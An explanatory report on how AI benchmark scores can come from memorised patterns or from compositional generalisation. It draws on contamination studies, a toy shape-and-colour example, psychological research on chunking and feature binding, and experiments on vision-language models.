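# Memorised patterns and compositional generalisation in tests of AI capability

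## Two ways to reach the same right answer

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can answer a test question correctly through memorisation or compositional generalisation. In memorisation, the system retrieves a stored pattern, which may be a configuration or a problem together with its answer. In compositional generalisation, it handles a new combination of parts that it has seen only in other combinations. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) gives an example from human vision, in which people who can perceive red triangles and blue squares can also perceive blue triangles.

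A test score is a count of right answers, and a model can reach a right answer through memorised patterns or compositional generalisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes answer accuracy as an "underdetermined proxy" for reasoning, meaning that different processes can produce the same score.

### Models, training data and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a picture, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. Most present-day models are trained to connect the two, rather than given rules written by programmers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model processes a large number of examples, called training data, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights.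 The model need not acquire a general rule, because weights that amount to a store of individual cases can fit the training examples just as well.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score is easiest to interpret when the items are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which look different but let a model learn what it needs to solve the test item. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared in it verbatim,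 an error the Olmo team has since fixed. For MBPP, a set of short programming problems, every test problem had at least one semantic duplicate. Developers filter their data mostly by looking for matching text, and no single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

A model can also be over-prepared for a test without having seen any of its questions. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to reason to solve its next problem, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

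Researchers describe how new an item is by its relation to the training distribution, meaning the kinds of input in the training data and how often each occurs. An item is in distribution if it comes from that range and out of distribution if it does not. The boundary depends on whether one counts individual features or combinations of them. A model's training data may include many green things and many stars but no green star. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, class a picture of a green star as out of distribution in this case, because the combination is new even though the colour and shape are familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, add a middle category, near-distribution, for items that are absent from the record of past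 cases but resemble them. They also point out that the training data of the large commercial models is mostly hidden, so outsiders have to estimate how familiar an item is.

### Twenty shapes and twenty colours

A small artificial world removes that difficulty. Suppose a system must look at a picture and name both the shape and the colour. With 20 shapes and 20 colours, there are 400 possible pairs. The experimenter trains the system on 300 of them, chosen so that every shape appears in 15 colours and every colour on 15 shapes. In the notation of Uselis and colleagues, this is a grid with *n* = 20 values per feature and *k* = 15 training pairs per value. The other 100 pairs are held-out combinations, meaning that the experimenter controlled the training data and knows they were absent from it. With a commercial model, one can usually say only that an item is recombined, meaning that its parts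 are familiar but the model is unlikely to have met them in that arrangement.

Three very different systems could sit this test.

The first is a table with 300 entries, one for each stored picture, with the right label beside each. This is a conjunctive code, in which each combination has its own entry and shares nothing with the others. The table scores 100% on trained pairs because it returns the stored label. It has no entry for a green star, which is one of the held-out pairs. If the rules force an answer and the table returns one of its 300 labels at random, it will always get the pair wrong, because "green star" is not among them. It will still get the shape right 5% of the time, because 15 of the 300 labels are stars, and the colour right equally often.

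The second system has the same 300 entries but returns the label of the stored picture most like the one it is shown. For a trained pair, that is the identical picture, so this system also scores 100%. The green star has no identical stored picture, but 30 stored pictures differ from it in exactly one feature: 15 stars in other colours and 15 green things of other shapes. As long as pictures sharing a shape or a colour are more alike than pictures sharing neither, the most similar picture must be one of these 30. The system will therefore answer something like "blue star" or "green circle", with one feature right and the other wrong, and the same argument applies to all 100 held-out pairs. Which feature it gets right depends on how it measures likeness. If a change of colour alters the picture less than a change of shape, it will name every shape in the held-out pairs correctly and every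 colour incorrectly.

The third system has one stored entry for each shape and one for each colour, 40 in all, and reads the two features off the picture independently. This is a compositional code, in which a green star and a green circle share the same entry for green. The system scores 100% on the trained pairs and also on the held-out pairs, such as a green star, because it already has entries for green and for star.

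| System | Trained pairs, both features right | Held-out pairs, both features right | Held-out pairs, average per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored pairs (random label if no match) | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Nearest stored pair | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Shape and colour coded separately | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No amount of further testing on the trained pairs would distinguish the three systems. On the held-out pairs, the scoring rule matters a good deal. The nearest-pair system gets 50% of features right on average, compared with 5% for pure guessing, but it gets no combinations right. A researcher who reports only the average across features could easily mistake it for a system that composes imperfectly.

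*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) sorts held-out combinations by whether they differ from the nearest trained combination in one feature or two. A difference of two features is the harder test, and if every feature value appears in training, it is possible only when combinations have at least three features. With three features, a nearest-match system would get one of the three right on this harder test.

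The separately coded system has a second advantage, which is how little it has to see. Uselis and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the internal code for a pair, a list of numbers, is simply the code for the shape plus the code for the colour. The code for a green star then follows from three other pairs:

green star = green circle + red star − red circle

The red and circle terms cancel, leaving green plus star. If the codes for the individual shapes and colours are sufficiently independent of one another, two training pairs per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the remaining pairs. In the 20-by-20 world, 40 pairs would be enough to get the other 360 right, whereas a lookup table needs all 400.

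Trained networks need more examples than this ideal requires. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators on grids of shapes and colours. Accuracy on held-out pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared in two training pairs on average, and reached 100% in every setting where the average was six or more.

### Real systems between the three

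The three systems are simplified extremes, and most real ones probably fall somewhere between them. In another experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the generator had to draw a given number of objects in a given colour. When training covered a quarter of the possible combinations, it got the colour right on 79.9% of held-out requests and the number on only 38.2%. When training covered three quarters, the figures were 99.9% and 97.4%. The generator was perfect on trained combinations throughout, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the difference.

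Some trained networks also behave like the nearest-pair system. Sethi and colleagues trained generators to draw arrows at various positions and at four angles, then asked for new angles. The arrows always landed in the right place, but nearly all of them pointed in the closest direction from training. This test was harder than the green star because the angle itself was new, not just its pairing with a position. Uselis and colleagues found similarly uneven results in image recognition, using three values per feature and two training pairs per value. Accuracy was near 100% on trained pairs. On unseen pairs, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78%, yet in every dataset at least one feature lost only between 3% and 17%. This pattern is consistent with retrieving the nearest case, but a network that had learned one feature properly and was guessing the other from some accidental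 cue would produce much the same numbers.

The evidence for language models also points to a mixture. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on medical questions, divided by whether the model could reconstruct the question from memory. On multiple-choice items, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Recall may explain some of that gap, but a question that many websites repeat may also concern a fact that many websites explain. The paper also compared two models from each of six providers and examined the questions that only the larger model answered correctly. For all six providers, these questions were less reconstructable than the larger model's questions in general, by 6.5 points on average, so the larger models' advantage does not seem to come from recalling the questions.

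It may be impossible to attribute an answer to just one route. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, review research on the internal workings of language models and conclude that an output usually comes from several mechanisms working in parallel. Some are sound and others crude, and they can duplicate, support or outweigh one another. A stored association and a general procedure can therefore both contribute to the same word.

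### When recall is the right method

Recall can be the right way to answer a question. Nwadike and colleagues cite a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". A person who had never met the term could hardly derive it from the question, so answering requires recall. Queloz and Beckmann add that quick heuristics make a model more efficient, because it can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network. If the only inputs were ever the 300 trained pairs, the table would be as accurate as any other system.

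The score can mislead when someone uses it to predict performance on new cases. Suppose a buyer sees 100% on the trained pairs and installs the system where all 400 pairs occur equally often. A quarter of the inputs are now new. The separately coded system stays at 100%, while the table and the nearest-pair system drop to 75%. The loss grows with the share of new combinations, which can become very large because adding a third feature with 20 values turns 400 combinations into 8,000. Uselis and colleagues examined which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, and found that many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple", were rare or missing.

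Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor in the buyer's position. Her diagnostic model scores 95% on a medical benchmark, but she is consulting it because her patient is unusual. To apply that score to this patient, she would have to know which benchmark cases are similar, and that depends on the disease she is trying to identify.

This report uses "substitution" for the error behind such a forecast, in which recall of a memorised pattern stands in for the composition that the testers wanted to measure. Whether recall counts as substitution depends on the purpose of the test. Retrieving "green star" counts if the examiner wanted to know whether the system can put green and star together, but retrieving "appeal to ignorance" doesn't if the examiner wanted to test the model's vocabulary. Contamination, the leaking of test items into the training data, makes substitution easy. If 50 of the 100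 held-out pairs leaked, the table of stored pairs would score 50% on a test of new combinations without combining anything. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a language model in this situation to a student who received the exam questions in advance.

A written explanation does not rule out substitution. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that solved a problem correctly, solved it again after it was reworded, and then produced the right answer with a full chain of reasoning when given only a few keywords. If the keywords no longer specified the problem, the model could not have worked out the solution and must have recalled it. This is a single case, but anyone who had seen only the first two answers would probably have concluded that the model understood the problem.

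Three questions follow. The first is what the two routes are, in people as well as in machines. Psychologists have long studied stored patterns, which they call chunks, and there are several formal definitions of a new combination. The second is how a test can separate the routes when the tester, unlike the experimenter with the coloured shapes, did not choose the training data. The third is whether anyone can detect substitution after a model has answered, using its answers, its training data or its internal activity.

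## Chunks: how people store familiar patterns

In psychology, a chunk is a group of elements that a person stores and recognises as one unit because they have often occurred together. The word "cat" is a chunk for anyone who reads English. The term comes from research on short-term memory, which people use, for instance, to remember a phone number between hearing it and dialling it.

### A limit on items

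In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the American psychologist George Miller asked what limits short-term memory. One possibility was the amount of information, measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If bits were the limit, they should be able to repeat back only two or three of the words.

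In an experiment that Miller reports, people who heard one item per second could repeat about nine binary digits or about five words. Nine binary digits carry 9 bits of information and five words carry about 50, so people recalled more than five times as much information with the words, while the number of items fell by less than half. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of items, which he called chunks. The seven in his title was approximate, and later estimates have tended to be lower. Chase and Simon (1973) used a figure of about five in *Perception in Chess*.

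If the limit is on the number of items, people can remember more by making each item bigger, which Miller called recoding. For example, the list 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, twice as many as most people can repeat. A person can split it into threes and replace each triple with a digit, using 0 to 7 for the eight possible triples. 101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0, and the whole list becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6. Six digits are easy to remember, and the person reverses the code to repeat the original list.

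The psychologist Sidney Smith taught codes of this kind to 20 people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. Their spans increased, but by less than the arithmetic predicted. Smith then drilled himself on each code. He could remember 12 digits from 0 to 7, each standing for three binary digits, and he reached the predicted span of 36 binary digits. With groups of four and five he reached about 40. Miller attributes the weaker results to slow translation, which makes people lose part of the next group while they are still working on the last one. To benefit fully from a chunk, a person therefore has to recall it as a unit rather than work it out from the rule.

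### When a group of letters counts as a chunk

Smith's code reduced the number of items to remember but not the amount of information. Six digits from 0 to 7 hold 18 bits, the same as 18 binary digits, and a random list has no regularity to compress. But some combinations of letters in English words and of pieces on a chessboard are far more common than chance would predict, so storing those combinations shortens the description of a word or position. Singaravadivelan and Langley (2026) therefore call the creation of chunks "a compression device" in *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks*.

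Miller admitted that psychologists were "not very definite about what constitutes a chunk". The five words in the memory experiment, for instance, were also about 15 speech sounds. For a sequence of symbols, two conditions make the term exact:

- The elements occur together more often than they would in a random shuffle of the same sequence.
- Adding the group to a dictionary shortens the total description, including the dictionary.

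The 20-letter sequence FACEBFACEDFACEBDFACE uses an alphabet of 13 letters, A to M. A four-bit code has 16 values, enough for the letters and three spare symbols, X, Y and Z, to name chunks. The sequence takes 20 × 4 = 80 bits. The pair FA occurs four times, compared with an average of 0.8 times in a random shuffle. Replacing each FA with X removes one four-bit symbol in four places, which saves 16 bits, but the dictionary needs 8 bits to spell out FA once. The net saving is 16 − 8 = 8 bits. In general, replacing a pair that occurs *k* times saves 4*k* − 8 bits.

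| New dictionary entry | Sequence | Bits for sequence | Bits for dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FACEBFACEDFACEBDFACE | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| X = FA | XCEBXCEDXCEBDXCE | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Y = CE | XYBXYDXYBDXY | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Z = XY | ZBZDZBDZ | 32 | 24 | 56 |

The process stops there because no pair in the last row occurs more than twice. A pair can be much more common than chance and still not be worth storing. EB occurs twice in the original sequence, compared with 0.4 times in a shuffle, so it is five times as common as chance, the same ratio as FA. But storing a pair that occurs only twice saves nothing. EB might well be worth storing in a longer sequence, so what counts as a chunk depends on how much the learner has seen.

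The last chunk, Z, consists of two other chunks. A single entry that spelled out FACE would take fewer bits, for a total of 48, not counting those needed to mark where an entry ends. The nested version saves space only if FA and CE also appear elsewhere, as in FADE or ICED. Each such appearance saves 4 bits, so two make up the difference and a third makes the nested dictionary smaller. By this accounting, a learner has reason to store the parts separately if it meets them in many combinations, but not if it always meets the same whole.

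### Five seconds at a chessboard

The best-known evidence for chunks comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and, as Chase and Simon recount, found that the masters considered about as many moves as the others, perhaps even fewer. They differed in what they could remember. After looking for five seconds or less at a position from an unfamiliar game, masters and grandmasters could typically put back 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces correctly.

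Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur (Class A in the American ratings) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces of real positions at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later read the averages for the random positions off the published graph as 2.0 pieces for the master, 2.5 for the amateur and 3.0 for the beginner.

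A better general memory should have helped the master on both kinds of board. Chase and Simon proposed that real positions contain arrangements the master knows, and that each takes up only one place in his memory. These arrangements seem to be smaller than whole positions. In a follow-up with nine positions from master games, the master recognised four within a second, but recalled those only slightly better than the other five (83% of pieces compared with 79%).

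Chase and Simon used a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The pieces a player placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, so the researchers treated any longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. As a check, they compared successive pieces with random pairs from the same boards. Pieces placed in quick succession were much more likely than random pairs to defend one another, stand on adjacent squares, or share a colour or type. For pieces separated by a long pause, such relations were much closer to chance. Of 77 chunks that the master produced, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, all of them common in games.

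The researchers had also expected stronger players to have larger chunks but no more of them. On middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled more chunks per position (7.7, compared with 5.7 and 5.3). Chase and Simon suggest that he may organise chunks into larger groups, or may fill some squares by working out where pieces usually stand. De Groot had pointed out that a player could get more than 44% of pieces right by setting out the typical master-game position, so part of the master's advantage may come from informed guessing. The experiment had only one player at each level, so it could not establish why the master recalled more chunks.

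### A small advantage on random boards

Strong chess players recall random positions slightly better than weak players do, although textbooks turned the random-board result into a general rule that experts lose their advantage when the material is meaningless. Gobet and Simon checked the rule against 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for three to ten seconds. In 12 of them, the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest, which would happen with a probability of only 0.0017 if skill made no difference. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. For every 400 points of Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players, players recall roughly one more piece from random positions and about five more from real ones. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect the small effect on random positions.

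Gobet and Simon propose that stronger players remember more of a random board because it contains, by accident, a few small arrangements that also occur in games. A player who has stored more arrangements is more likely to know some of them. Masters may also know the geometry of the board better, and there is some separate evidence that they do. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the advantage. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters who saw a random board for five seconds put an average of 1.0 pieces on wrong squares, compared with 3.1 for experts, the level below master, and 3.4 for Class A players. These differences were not statistically significant, but if masters had been guessing more, they would be expected to make more of these errors.

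Gobet and Simon tested the first of these explanations with CHREST, a computer program that models how chess players perceive and remember positions. In their *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996), a simplified version of the program learned from several thousand grandmaster positions. It looked at 20 squares of each position, about as many as a person can look at in five seconds. It took the pieces within two squares of each one and sorted them through a branching network of stored patterns, adding a branch for each new pattern. To recall a new board, it again looked at 20 squares and listed the pieces in every pattern it recognised.

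The program's recall of real positions averaged 65.4% across networks of different sizes. Its recall of random boards rose slightly as its store of patterns grew, up to 23.4%, although it had learned only from games. A large store of game patterns can therefore produce a small advantage on random boards without any improvement in general memory. Human masters may also use other methods. The program's results mean that scrambling familiar material for a test, including a test of language models on random chess positions, makes it much less familiar but does not remove every familiar fragment.

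Gobet and Simon's *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) reports an experiment in which players from Class A to grandmaster tried to remember up to five positions after seeing each for five seconds. The experts recalled more pieces than would fit in about seven ordinary chunks, the assumed limit of short-term memory. Template theory, Gobet and Simon's extension of the chunking account, proposes that some chunks grow into templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary between games. A single template can then cover much of a board.

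Templates are unlikely to explain the random-board advantage, because a random board has no overall pattern for a template to match. The simpler chunking theory also remains useful. *Expert Memory* compares chunking and template theories with two rivals and finds chunking theory consistent with most of the evidence, despite repeated criticism.

### New wholes from stored parts

A template mixes memory with composition, since the core comes from memory and the player fills the slots from the board. Ordinary chunks can do something similar because small chunks can combine into larger ones. Miller describes a trainee telegraph operator who at first hears each dot and dash as a separate item, but with practice hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. In *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a doctoral thesis on how people and computer models learn sequences, Wu (2025) argues that learners can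 reuse and transfer chunks in this way, and describes the result as "seeing the new via composing the known".

Gobet and Simon report that the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma assembled chess positions from the quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these positions about as well as those from real games, although some were not legal. When he instead moved all four quarters of a single position to new places, recall fell nearly to the level of random boards. The players could thus reuse familiar quarters in new combinations, as long as each quarter stayed in its original place.

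Gobet and Simon tested the role of location by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. A mirror image keeps every attack and defence between pieces, so a player who stores only those relations should recall it as well as the original. The players recalled the mirror images less well, and Gobet and Simon conclude that each chunk is a specific pattern in a specific location. In the terms used for coloured shapes, the pattern and its location form a conjunctive code, while the board as a whole consists of reusable parts. The evidence for location isn't quite conclusive, because a mirror image also reverses the direction of relations, so a player who had stored "the bishop stands to the right of the pawn" would have trouble with it too.

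These experiments make it hard to separate memory sharply from composition, because whether an answer counts as recall or composition depends on the size of the stored units and on what the test varies. In the world of 20 shapes and 20 colours, suppose a system has stored 300 whole pairs, including a blue star and a green circle but no green star, and can place any stored object above any other. It can draw a blue star above a green circle even if it has never seen the two together, but it can't draw a green star. The system would therefore appear fully compositional on a test that varied only the arrangement of objects, but would show no composition on one that varied colour and shape.

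Practice can also change what counts as a part. For example, people can learn to treat a combination of colour and shape as a single unit, or to recall an answer they once had to calculate. Chase and Simon similarly describe chess mastery as slow, deliberate reasoning that has become fast perception. A claim that a system composes is therefore incomplete unless the parts are specified.

### Chunks in computer models

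Singaravadivelan and Langley argue that chunks can support new combinations only together with concepts. They define a chunk as a configuration of elements, such as a determiner followed by a noun ("the cat"), and a concept as a category whose members share regularities, such as nouns. A learner needs chunks to build larger structures and concepts to apply a known structure to new members of a category.

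The TRELLIS program keeps two linked hierarchies in memory. One groups chunks by their contents, and the other groups words and phrases by the neighbours they appear with. If "cat" and "dog" appear among similar neighbours, the program places them close together and can use a pattern it learned with one for the other, so it can generate combinations that never occurred in training.

They tested TRELLIS on artificial grammars of three sizes, training it on 320 sentences at a time and testing it on 80 others. They measured how well it grouped the words of new sentences into phrases, and how well the sentences it generated followed the grammar, with partial credit for each correct phrase. Errors on both measures fell to about 20% almost immediately and then to low percentages, even with the largest grammar.

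The result is less impressive as a model of how chunks arise, because each training sentence came with a tree that showed which words belonged together. TRELLIS learned to classify and reuse these chunks, but a child also has to find their boundaries in speech. The smallest grammar is also a weak test of composition. All its sentences have the same five-word form, as in "the cat saw a dog", so a program that had memorised one tree could group the words of every sentence correctly. The larger grammars are better tests because they allow strings of adjectives and prepositional phrases. Singaravadivelan and Langley did not compare the program's errors or learning speed with those of people, so it is known to resemble human chunking only in its design.

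In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for chunks in the internal activity of neural networks. They define a chunk as a pattern of activity, across some of the network's units, that recurs often. For small networks, they converted the activity into strings of labels and repeatedly merged the most frequent adjacent pairs, much as FA and CE became chunks in the letter example. Text compression software merges pairs in a similar way, as do the programs that divide text into tokens, the units that language models read. In small networks trained on sequences containing the pattern ABCD, a distinct pattern of activity recurred wherever ABCD appeared.

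For LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion weights, the researchers averaged the model's activity across occurrences of a word and used the resulting pattern to detect that word in new text. This worked well for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", with few false alarms. When the researchers set the relevant units to the pattern for one of these words, the model's text moved towards that topic. When they set the units to zero, the model could avoid the word even after a prompt that invited it.

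These experiments show that recurring words produce recognisable activity inside the model and that this activity influences its behaviour, but they fall short of showing human-like chunking. A familiar input will produce similar activity each time in almost any network, including one that stores each case separately. The researchers did not test for the memory limits or the pauses between groups that led psychologists to infer chunks in people.

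Their most direct test of reuse suggests that a network, unlike a person, may need help to use a part it has already stored. Two small networks learned the sequences ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then had to learn ABCDLMN, which joins the first sequence to the end of the third. Whenever one network reached D, the researchers replaced its internal state with one that had earlier led it to predict L. This made it do better than the other network, which learned without help.

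A similar question remains open about how the language model stores "cheesecake". An English speaker can store the word as a single chunk and still recognise "cheese" and "cake" inside it. Wu and colleagues used a detector that could tell the model's patterns for the three words apart, but this does not show whether the pattern for "cheesecake" reuses parts of the other two or is stored separately.

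## Feature integration: how separate features become one object

A person who sees a red square might recognise it as a single stored unit, like the word "cheesecake", or register red and square separately and then join them. Psychologists call this joining feature integration, or binding. It becomes difficult when several objects are in view, because someone who has registered red, green, square and circle still has to work out which colour belongs to which shape.

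### Searching for one feature or two

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, automatically and across the whole field of view at once. Joining these features takes focused attention, which moves from one location to the next. Features within the same focus of attention become one object.

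The theory predicts how long people take to find something. A red letter among green ones differs from the others in a single feature, so extra green letters should hardly slow the search. A green T among green Xs and brown Ts is unique only in its combination of features, called a conjunction, so people should have to check the letters one at a time, and each extra letter should add a fixed amount of time. Psychologists call the added time per item the search slope.

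Treisman and Gelade showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and timed how long they took to report whether a target was there. The other letters, called distractors, were always green Xs and brown Ts. When people looked for a green T, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds if the target was present and 67.1 if it was absent. When they looked for any blue letter or any S, which they could spot by one feature, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds if the target was present. It added 25.1 if the target was absent, perhaps because people looked over the card before answering no.

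The two slopes for the green T fit a search that checks items one at a time and stops on finding the target. With *n* items, a person checks all *n* if the target is absent, and finds it after (*n* + 1)/2 checks on average if it is present. If each check takes *c* milliseconds, each extra item should therefore add *c* to the search time when the target is absent and *c*/2 when it is present. The observed ratio of the target-present slope to the target-absent slope was 0.43, close to the predicted half.

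On cards with a single letter, people recognised the green T in 422 milliseconds, slightly faster than either kind of single-feature target. So the combination itself was no harder to recognise, and it slowed people down only when other objects were present.

General difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either. When Treisman and Gelade used colours and letters that were harder to tell apart, each extra item added 55.1 milliseconds to the time taken to find a target that was present, compared with 20.5 for an easy set. In both cases, search time still rose in a straight line with the number of items. In another experiment, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This took up to three seconds, longer than finding a coloured letter, but the time did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses.

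A straight-line rise in search time with display size is still weaker evidence of one-at-a-time checking than it seems. Pashler (1987) proposed that people move from one clump of items to the next and process all the items in a clump at once, which would also produce a straight line. People can also save time by looking only at items of the target's colour. Kristjánsson and Egeth (2020) describe feature integration theory as still remarkably influential, although later research has supported some parts of it and corrected others.

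### Features joined to the wrong object

If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to each object should sometimes join them wrongly. They might report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle, an error Treisman and Gelade call an illusory conjunction. They cite earlier work in which people heard the pitch of one tone with the loudness of another. In another of their earlier experiments, people who responded too quickly to simple drawings of faces combined the features wrongly on about 20% of trials.

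Experience limits these errors. Treisman and Gelade note that people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, even when they are attending to something else. A learned expectation can supply the right combination without any binding. Such expectations help much less with an arbitrary pairing, such as a purple E.

### Practice can turn a combination into one unit

People may also be able to avoid binding features by learning a combination as a whole, which psychologists call unitisation. A unitised combination is like a chunk whose parts are features of a single object. Treisman and Gelade looked for this effect with the green T. Two people completed 13 blocks of practice, 1,664 trials in all. They became faster over the first seven blocks, but their search times still rose linearly with the number of letters. The researchers concluded that colour and shape are difficult, and perhaps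 impossible, to unitise.

Much longer practice with line patterns gave a different result. Lightfoot and Shiffrin (1992), in *On the Unitization of Novel, Complex Visual Stimuli*, trained people for 50 days on unfamiliar characters, each a frame with three line segments inside. Characters in a set shared segments, so a person had to examine at least two segments to identify a character. For a target that stayed the same throughout, the slope on target-absent trials fell from about 240 milliseconds per item to about 80, levelling off after 35 to 40 sessions.

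Lightfoot and Shiffrin tested whether the slopes had fallen only because people had learned to compare the segments in a better order. They regrouped the characters so that targets and distractors no longer shared any inner segments. One segment was now enough to reject a distractor, so anyone comparing segments should have improved immediately. Instead, the slopes declined gradually over 15 sessions, which suggests that people were still comparing whole characters.

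The learned units were also quite specific. Lightfoot and Shiffrin trained new participants on characters without frames, and their slopes quickly became low. Adding the frames then made performance at least as poor as it had been at the start of training, even though the inner segments had not changed.

Goldstone (2000), in *Unitization during Category Learning*, found a similar effect in a sorting task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing Is Seeing* describes how participants learned to put one complicated string of doodles in one category and its near misses in another. Checking all five parts of the string became much easier with practice, while a task that depended on one part did not. Goldstone found that after long practice, people responded faster than a model that combined evidence from separately perceived parts would allow.

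Recognition speed can test such a model. In a simple version, a person detects each of a string's five parts within half a second on 80% of trials, and the detections are independent. The person then detects all five within half a second on only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of trials. If the person correctly recognises the whole string that quickly on 60% of trials, separate detection cannot explain that speed.

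Unitisation therefore has three signs: search time falls with practice on a particular combination, responses are too fast for the parts to have been processed separately, and the advantage may disappear when the combination changes. Search time may still increase with the number of items, as Lightfoot and Shiffrin's participants still took about 80 milliseconds per item on target-absent trials. For an AI model without useful response times, the most practical sign is the loss of the advantage after a part is replaced.

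### Why shared parts cause interference

For *n* colours and *m* shapes, a conjunctive code needs *n* × *m* units and a compositional code needs *n* + *m*. In the world of 20 colours and 20 shapes, that is 400 units compared with 40. Adding a third feature with 20 values raises the numbers to 8,000 and 60.

Representing colour and shape with separate units requires fewer units, but it becomes ambiguous when several objects are present. A red square and a green circle activate the units for red, green, square and circle, and so do a green square and a red circle. With three objects that all differ in colour and shape, the same active units fit 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible scenes, and with five objects they fit 120. A conjunctive code, which has a unit for each combination of colour and shape, avoids this ambiguity because each of these scenes activates a different set of units.

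The arithmetic that allows a compositional code to generalise also produces this confusion. In the additive code that Uselis and colleagues analysed, the code for a green star equals green circle + red star − red circle. Moving the last term to the other side gives:

green star + red circle = green circle + red star

If a system represents a scene by adding up the codes of its objects, these two scenes are identical to it.

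A system can keep track of which features belong to which object by processing the objects one at a time or by recording each feature together with its location. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, do something like the latter when they divide an image into small patches with a separate code for each. The patches keep some information about where each feature is, so the model won't inevitably mix up the features of different objects. Other objects can still interfere when the model has to select one object from many that share its features.

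### Search failures in the models of 2024

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave the classic search task to four leading models: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the single-feature version, the models had to find, for example, a green circle among red circles. Their accuracy was perfect with up to 50 distractors. In the conjunction version, they had to find, for example, a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects increased.

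Campbell and colleagues compare this with people who have to answer at a glance. The comparison is loose because the prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering, which gave them some opportunity to work through the objects one by one.

Errors also depended on how the objects shared features. In a separate task, the models described scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. The researchers counted sets of three objects in which one pair shared one feature and another pair shared a different feature, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Swapping features within this set can produce a yellow X that isn't in the scene. The models made more errors on scenes with more of these sets.

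Separating the objects also helped. In a visual analogy task, GPT-4v reported all the features correctly on 85% of trials when the objects appeared in one image and on 100% when each pair had its own image. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, kept a single image but drew three horizontal lines across it and told the model to scan it in sequence. GPT-4o's score for searching flat scenes, which combines accuracy with and without a target, rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Written instructions alone were not enough. Both results suggest the models could recognise the individual features but had trouble handling many objects together.

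Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors imply a compositional code, because a strict conjunctive code would not mix features between objects. They could not check this directly because the leading models were closed to outside researchers.

### Inside an open model

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion weights. They made pictures of a single letter, using four letters and four colours, and placed each of the 16 combinations in 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the model's internal representation of the patch containing the letter, then measured how similar the 16 averages were.

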